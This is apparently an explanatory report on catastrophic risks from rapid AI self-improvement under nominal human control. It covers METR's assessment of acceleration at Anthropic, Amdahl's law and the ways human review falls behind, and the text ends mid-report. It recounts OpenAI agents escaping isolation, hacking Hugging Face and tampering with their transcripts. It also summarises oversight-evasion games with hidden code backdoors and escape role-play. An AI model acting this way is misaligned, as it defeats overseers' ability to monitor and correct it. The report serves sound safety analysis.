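# Catastrophic risks from a rapid AI transition in which people still make the decisions

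## What a rapid AI transition with people in charge means

In a rapid AI transition, AI capabilities that would once have taken years to develop arrive in months. People can stay in charge throughout, in the sense that engineers still choose what to build, executives still decide what to release and governments still give the orders. The transition could still end in catastrophe because nobody catches an error, because companies or states race each other, or because somebody uses the new systems to take power.

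In this report, a catastrophe is either harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of humanity's ability to govern itself. A regime that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would qualify even if it killed few people. So would a world in which parliaments kept meeting but AI systems made all the important decisions and people could not regain control of them. A market crash or a wave of layoffs would not qualify on its own, though either could help lead to a catastrophe.

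Much of the speed comes from AI itself. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, now hand a large part of their AI R&D (the research and engineering that produce new models) to AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step instruction. As of December 2026, people still run this work. But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that at Anthropic, a US developer, the company's model Claude was leading 26% of the work by August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents complete, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. AP (2026) reported an outside estimate that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier.

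### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic statement of where a rapid AI transition could lead is "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", drafted in 1963 and published in 1965 or 1966, depending on the source. Its author, I. J. Good, was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

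As Gizmodo pointed out, people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition and the essay's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. The condition is odd because people stay in control by learning how from the machine, so their control depends on the machine's honesty. Earlier, Good (1962) had wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

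Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for AI systems designing and building more capable successors, generation after generation. Full RSI needs no human contribution and could lead to an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, uses that term for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

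Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not automatically produce an intelligence explosion. Better AI acts as a larger research workforce, which finds improvements faster, but the easy improvements come first and each later one takes more effort. The returns to research effort, or r, determine which effect is stronger once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1, holds its pace at exactly 1, and slows below 1. Chan and colleagues think the evidence, though thin, suggests that r is above 1. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, warns that an extreme explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

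### Four degrees of human participation

Human participation means that people make real decisions in AI development or use by setting goals, reviewing work, or approving or stopping steps. Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for operating undersea equipment remotely. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorted AI agents by the user's remaining role, from operator down to observer. Four levels are enough for the risks discussed here: people direct the work, review it, only approve it, or can only stop it.

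*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a good example of people directing research that AI carries out. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is better evidence about who does what in a research project than about the safety problem.

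Reviewing begins when AI produces the work and a person reads it before it takes effect. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Favaro and Clark report that human review has become a bottleneck as a result. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. The reviewer is useful, but it also means that one AI system is now checking another.

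Feng and colleagues illustrate all their levels with the same example. A user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user is only an approver, the agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments. It picks the sources and datasets itself, then asks the user for passwords and, before writing up, for confirmation of a format it has already chosen. The user can refuse, but by then the agent has made the choices that shape the answer, such as which data to rely on, without asking. Feng and colleagues worry that users at this level drift into rubber-stamping, and that a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims or uses methods its developers did not intend, could use their inattention to win approval for riskier steps. They also note that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that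 can earn money alone.

Without approvals, the user becomes an observer. The agent writes its own research questions, downloads government data, analyses it and delivers a finished report. The user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch that halts everything. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". An off-switch cannot correct the agent's work, so the user must either let the whole run continue or lose all of it, and must judge from a log when to stop it.

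Feng and colleagues argue that the user's role is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. That seems right, and it means that a company that moves from reviewing to approving has made a choice, even if it was under pressure. A company can also have several degrees of human involvement at once. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, Business Today reported. An automated monitor screens their actions before execution, and about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers. Staff who direct a project and review its code may therefore see very few of the individual actions in between.

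Any of these degrees can exist in name only. Human control is meaningful when the people involved have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, but they may have only the authority. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives the example of a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". The law leaves the decision to the judge, but Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, doubts that the judge will ever go against the label. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly is called automation bias. Conitzer argues that if experienced judges defer to simple software in a familiar setting, people will find it far harder to resist a superhuman system that makes a case about its still more capable successor.

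### Three futures

Favaro and Clark sketch three ways the present trend could go. In the first, it stalls. Progress may level off in an S-curve, chips or electricity may run short, or the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more computing power and data. Today's AI would still spread through the economy and change a great deal, but societies would have more time to adapt than in the other two cases. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely, because every capability they can measure has so far kept to the same trend.

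In the second future, AI does most of AI R&D while people set research directions and judge results. Companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. The gains compound, but the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it in its code reviews. Favaro and Clark believe we are probably heading toward this future.

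In the third scenario, full RSI, AI systems build their own successors, the availability of computing power sets the pace, and people move most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that AI runs. The two authors are least certain about whether the systems would stay aligned in this scenario. Models might solve alignment problems that human researchers have not, or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound across generations, growing more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control.

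Anthropic has a financial interest in the subject. Fortune (2026) observed that the essay appeared as the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. Conitzer doubts that any company would market its product by describing the damage it could do. That is a fair reply, but it does not quite settle the matter, because a warning that a product may soon improve itself also advertises how capable the product is. The stronger reason to take the second future seriously is that the division of labour at Anthropic and OpenAI already looks a lot like it.

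This section covers the second future and the move from it to the third. Favaro and Clark think that move depends on AI acquiring research judgement, which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Their evidence that AI is acquiring it is suggestive at best. They took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. A model acting as judge preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's own move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Clark nonetheless puts the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His company, Anthropic, told investors that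 it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely for fully autonomous design of new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

It may be hard to tell when the second future has become the third. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense, and the group soon found that it had to define the term. If RSI means that AI speeds up the whole process while people still do some of the steps, it describes the present. If AI does everything and people only supply more hardware or approve the steps it proposes, this is still the second future on paper, since a person signs off every generation. Conitzer worries that the people signing may at some point stop understanding the process and let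 it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. A company could move from the second future to the third in this way without changing its procedures. A better test than counting signatures is whether the people who sign could still change the outcome.

One response is pacing, or slowing capability gains so that safety work and outside checks can keep up. Favaro and Clark want the world to have that option, and expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

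### Where the harm could come from

AI systems might themselves act against people, as has already happened on a small scale. Chan and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026, roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were assigned to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The catastrophic version is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Chan and colleagues count the marginalisation or extinction of humanity among its extreme outcomes.

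People might also use AI against other people. The system can work exactly as its operator wishes, so progress on alignment does not prevent this kind of harm and may even help the operator. Favaro and Clark mention mass surveillance and influence operations that tailor manipulation to each person. Chan and colleagues add that automating key functions of the state could let a would-be ruler rely on the cooperation of fewer people.

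A rapid transition can also cause harm that nobody chose. A government that sees a rival approaching a decisive military lead may strike first out of fear and start a war that neither side wanted. Speed can do damage even without hostility, because AI does not speed up every task equally. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time.

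## How AI speeds up its own development while people direct it

Most of these dangers get worse the faster AI improves, so it matters how fast it can improve and what slows it down. People direct the research, and they also limit its pace because they read and decide more slowly than AI systems run.

### The feedback loop

The loop in which AI speeds up its own development starts with ordinary research work, such as making training code more efficient. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and a real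 training run would speed up by far less than 52 times.

Faster training code lets a company train a better model on the same chips. Other software improvements let the same chips run more copies of a finished model. Either way, the company gains research labour it can use almost immediately. Better chips would also help, but manufacturing them takes years, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

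The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could produce about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though Chan and colleagues allow for this being ten times too high or too low. The estimate holds only if an AI system as good as an expert needs about as much computing power as today's models and the company diverts all its computing power from customers. But even a tenth of the lowest estimate would equal the work of 200,000 researchers.

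### Returns to research effort

Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating progress depends on r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues derive it from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of effective research labour, human or automated. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up with more labour, and β (beta) sets how much harder each improvement becomes as the software gets better.

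Today a company raises E partly by hiring. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A, because software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore make E proportional to A. The percentage rate at which software improves is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and if it is smaller, every improvement lowers it. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

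The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who fitted the relationship to the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the current figure for training efficiency. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

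That calculation starts on the day AI takes over all of AI research, which has not happened yet, and assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. Infinitely many doublings would then take less than 19 months in total, so the equation implies infinite progress by a fixed date. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, since hardware speed is limited and researchers must solve some problems one after another. At some point r has to drop below 1, and nobody knows how much progress would come first.

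The estimates of r are also uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38, so the historical data are compatible with a loop that fizzles out. Computing power grew alongside the number of researchers in the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, so their method may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. The λ of 1.40 looks like a result of this. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would presumably duplicate each other's work. Correcting λ alone would not change the outlook much, since the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months with the same r and a λ of 1. An r below 1 would matter far more, because the acceleration would not sustain itself.

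The true value of r could also be higher. The estimates mostly ignore post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run. They also count researchers by the number of authors publishing in a field, and treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though many mediocre researchers may never find what one brilliant researcher would.

### What else could slow the loop

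Diminishing returns are already part of r, and other fields give reason to take them seriously. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues list three further frictions that their equation leaves out.

Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If convincing tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer and fewer tests, and the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for tests and training runs in the same proportion. If small experiments can predict results at large scale, the problem mostly disappears. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but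 nobody has shown how far this extends.

The supply of internet text that models train on is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. Developers increasingly have models attempt tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed, which works where a computer can check success quickly. AI research suits this method unusually well, and biology much less, which suggests that this loop could run fast inside AI companies before it does anywhere else.

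A frontier training run can last three months or more, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. But developers can improve one model repeatedly through post-training, without training a new one from scratch. Anthropic's recent training offers weak evidence that long runs need not set the pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, but the runs may have overlapped, so the dates do not show how long each one took.

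The remaining friction is work that AI cannot do. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this friction, but they have no data on which tasks AI will remain unable to do, or for how long. In the meantime, people do those tasks, so this is the friction that matters most for human participation.

### Amdahl's law and the cost of keeping people

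Amdahl's law gives the effect of the human share of the work on the overall pace:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

Here h is the share of the original work, measured in time, that only people can do, and a is how many times faster AI does the rest. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, 10 of them spent on work only people can do. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, it needs 9 days, so the project takes 19 days and the speed-up is about 5.3. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 human days would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 10. Halving the human share to 5 days raises that limit to 20.

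| How many times faster AI does its part | Speed-up if people do 10% | Speed-up if people do 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 20 |

When AI only doubles the speed of its part of the work, halving the part people do speeds up a company's development by about 5%, which is hardly worth a risk. When AI works 100 times faster, the same cut speeds up development by more than 80%, which is more than the company would gain by making the AI another ten times faster. So a developer's incentive to take people out of the process grows as its models improve, which is also when mistakes become more dangerous.

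Amdahl's law measures only time, so a manager can't use it to decide which hours to cut. An hour that an engineer spends catching a flaw in a new model slows the project as much as an hour wasted in a meeting. Human review is an obvious target for cuts because it already holds up the rest of the work.

The incentive to remove people is limited, because a company gains nothing if it then has to redo the work, and a badly supervised AI may produce a lot of work to redo. The formula also assumes that people and AI take turns. A researcher can start several agents and do something else while they run, so the human share of the work slows progress less than the formula implies. Companies still have an incentive to remove people from tasks that AI does reliably.

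### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how far this loop has gone comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Four of its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

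The headline estimate uses Anthropic's adaptation of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including the newest unreleased models raised this estimate from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7. Given their other uncertainties, METR's researchers said they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

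The researchers were confident that computing power had not caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it for training had not started growing faster. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have set off the change in late 2025, but could not explain why it had lasted. Their best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is suggestive, but other things changed in the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures across the industry and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

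Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does little research entirely on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

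Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its R&D in August, which supports this picture. Chan and colleagues explain that "led" means Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no other help, Anthropic would work at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If the true speed-up is near 2, much of it has to come from the other 74%, where people work with Claude's help. Some forecasters have extrapolated the growth in Claude's share to almost full automation by the end of 2027, but a few months of data are weak evidence for that, and Claude presumably took over the easiest tasks first.

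The philosopher Toby Ord raised the most specific objection to the estimate. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he thinks the scores show progress at about 1.4 times the old pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR relied mainly on evidence the public cannot see, not on the scores. Both seem to be right. The public data support an acceleration of between 1.4 and 1.9 times, and outsiders have to take METR's word for the rest. The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with its competitors instead of its own past, possibly because it was catching up.

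### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow the loop. The public version says that METR's researchers saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but that their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and they are not confident in it. Readers cannot check whether the researchers should be more or less confident. In a summary of the redactions, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

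McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, making the risks worse. This argument has some merit, but it means that the companies with the best evidence about self-improving AI have the strongest reason to withhold it.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a further concern that METR can hardly act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR nevertheless criticized Anthropic's public risk report from August, which had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. After also reading the private version, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates"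 the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The gap mattered because Anthropic had set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one year, by which point it planned to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic has since told investors that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from its next models.

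### Why self-reports, benchmarks and line counts mislead

People who use AI tools are poor judges of how much the tools help. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks. METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually made them 19% slower. The trial is still good evidence that programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Its tools are long obsolete, so it isn't good evidence that AI slows programmers down today.

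Anthropic's internal polls need the same caution. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that their labour was accelerated about 1.55 times. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey offered little evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

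By October, users of the best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive in informal polls on Slack. METR's researchers considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if individuals really were 12 times as productive, the company might only have doubled its pace. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if about 45% of what sets the pace, such as waiting for experiments, had not sped up at all.

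Benchmarks have a different weakness, because their designers need tasks that a computer can mark and much research can't be marked that way. In SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, a model has to fix a real bug, and the fix counts as a success if it passes the project's automated tests. In a study that METR's *Notes* summarise, the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from real work at OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. Naam is probably right that the tasks are shorter, but trends in workplace data are harder to interpret, because researchers may hand over harder jobs as the agents improve.

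Benchmarks can also miss progress. AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, although 80,000 Hours notes that their scores on mathematics tests had not been improving much faster than before. METR gave this as one reason its estimate might be too low.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what individual researchers achieve. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

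The discussion of his post includes a useful check. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, then code output could at most double, however fast the AI writes. An eightfold increase must mean that engineers now merge code that needs less of the other work, or code they would never have bothered to write before. One example of such extra code at Anthropic is the more than 800 fixes for one class of errors that Claude shipped in April. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years. The fixes are valuable, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they do not show that Anthropic's main research now goes that much faster.

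### What OpenAI's agents finish and what they leave to people

OpenAI's numbers are more useful because they cover work that its researchers hand to agents. The company estimated how long each task would take a person and how often the agent finished it without help. It reports that from March to October, the agents' success rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A person still had to step in on most of the longer tasks. The company cautions that some of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate.

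Results vary a great deal by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents also need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. In Amdahl's terms, that supervision keeps h from shrinking as fast as the success rates would imply.

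OpenAI's spending on agents has grown faster than any measure of what they achieve. In August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June the agents still worked less time than the people did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The models' progress sped up much less. OpenAI's version of the capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster, far short of the doubling at Anthropic. The two comparisons use different periods,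 and OpenAI's starting point may already include some of the acceleration. Still, a company can multiply its use of agents several times without its models improving much faster.

People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its specialists who had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, its September and November models. Post-training and safety specialists credited people with all of them. Some specialists in pre-training, the main training run, said they had developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another said they could still judge better than the AI which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

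## Why human checking falls behind

People who direct AI research still have to judge what the systems produce, and that job grows as the systems improve. Checking can fail because there is too much to read, the work is too hard to judge, reviewers stop paying attention, or they lack the skill. Hiring more reviewers would help with the volume but much less with the other problems.

### Volume

Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code turned human review into a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to review 400 lines in two hours a day, or one line every 18 seconds. Eight times as much code means 3,200 lines, which leaves 2.25 seconds for each. That is long enough to read a line but not to work out how it affects the rest of the program. Keeping to 18 seconds a line would take 16 hours a day. If the engineer keeps the old pace and hours, 2,800 lines go unread every day, and after four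 working weeks the backlog would take 140 working days to clear. The company must then either hold the code back, which wastes much of the gain in speed, or merge it unread.

If the amount of review stays the same, undetected mistakes grow faster than the code does. If the old code contained 100 mistakes a month and reviewers caught 60, they missed 40. Eight times as much code of the same quality contains 800 mistakes. Reviewers who read an eighth of it as carefully as before still catch 60, so they miss 740, more than 18 times as many. Skimming everything might catch more, since some mistakes are obvious. But to keep the number missed at 40 with the same review, AI would have to make about one-eighteenth as many mistakes per line. Anthropic doesn't claim an improvement that large. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now, and the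 company expects it to be better within the year.

Anthropic's automated reviewer does some of the checking. In a retrospective test, it caught about a third of a set of bugs that had all got past the engineers, so it can find mistakes that people miss. But somebody had eventually found all of those bugs, so the test is a poor guide to how well the tool catches the kinds nobody has noticed. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. If the tool caught a third of the 740 mistakes in the example, about 490 would still get through, 12 times as many as before. It would probably catch more than a third, because unread code also contains easy mistakes that a person would have spotted at once.

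How much a Claude reviewer adds also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the Claude that wrote the code. If two checkers each miss a third of all mistakes, together they miss about a ninth if their misses are unrelated, but a third if they overlook the same things. A model that misunderstood the purpose of some code while writing it may well misunderstand it again while reviewing it. Anthropic does not report how much the writer's and reviewer's errors overlap, so the catch rate is hard to interpret.

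Some of the evidence that less checking is needed has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and treats this as a sign that the code works. Corrections would also become rarer if engineers were looking less closely. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and one criterion is that the session needed no corrections, so less attentive engineers would raise the score. Most of the improvement is probably real, since Claude has also improved on tests that a computer marks.

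The growth in code extends well beyond Anthropic. GitHub, where developers build most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. The number of people able to review code can't have grown nearly as fast.

### Difficulty

More time does not help a reviewer who cannot tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges, human or AI, supervise stronger systems. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a flaw is easier to recognise when an opponent points it out than to find alone.

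Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much harder oversight gets as the gap in ability widens. They set up games in which one language model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from getting away with something. Models of different strengths played both roles, and the researchers gave each model a rating for each role using Elo, the scoring system that chess players use. As a rough measure of general ability they took the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Elo ratings translate directly into probabilities:

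P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G and H are the two players' ratings in the game. Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. A 400-point gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller rating gap in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues estimated the Guard's chances separately for four games.

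| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success when the system is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

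A judge who guesses gets half of all debates right, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. The rates fall further as the stronger system's lead grows.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to code review. The stronger model had to hide a flaw in a program so that the program still passed its normal tests, gave a wrong answer on one chosen input, and did not alert the Guard. More capable models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at writing flaws that worked. Among the flaws that worked, those from more capable models were no more likely to fool the Guard. That is mildly encouraging, although many of these flaws would have been obvious to a person, and a real attacker could spread one across several files. Debate gave the most hopeful results, because judges did better as they became more capable but debaters did not. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should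 look for checking tasks like this, where extra ability helps the overseer more than the system under review.

The figures in the table already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Whether this helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally able. The examples here assume that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If a game favours the overseer so much that it wins half the time against a system 800 points stronger, then with a trusted model halfway between them, each check spans only 400 points and succeeds about 91% of the time. Both checks have to succeed, so the chain works about 83% of the time instead of 50%. In a game that favours neither side, a direct check across 400 points works 9% of the time. Splitting it into two checks of 200 points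 gives each a 24% chance, so the chain works only about 6% of the time. Extra layers of AI reviewers therefore make oversight worse unless the task already favours the reviewer.

Frequent handovers to stronger systems add to the problem. If each handover carries a probability p of losing control for good, the chance of still having control after n handovers is (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative p of 5%, that chance drops to one half after about 13.5 handovers, which takes more than 13 years at one handover a year but just over one year at one a month. Engels and colleagues point out that a company taking this risk less often can therefore matter as much as reducing p.

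The percentages are not forecasts. All the overseers were language models, so the results don't show how well a human judge would perform. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to deceive, and that may differ from deception a model learns in training. Role-playing an escape is also much easier than carrying one out. The models date from early 2025 or before. The finding that oversight gets harder as the gap widens is more likely to hold up than any particular success rate.

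Since then, the Claude agents in Anthropic's weak-supervisor experiment have made progress on a version of this problem, though not yet at production scale. Chan and colleagues (2026) still describe reliable oversight by AI systems as unsolved and say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Agents may also tamper with the records that reviewers rely on, as the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face tried to do with their own transcripts.

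### Attention

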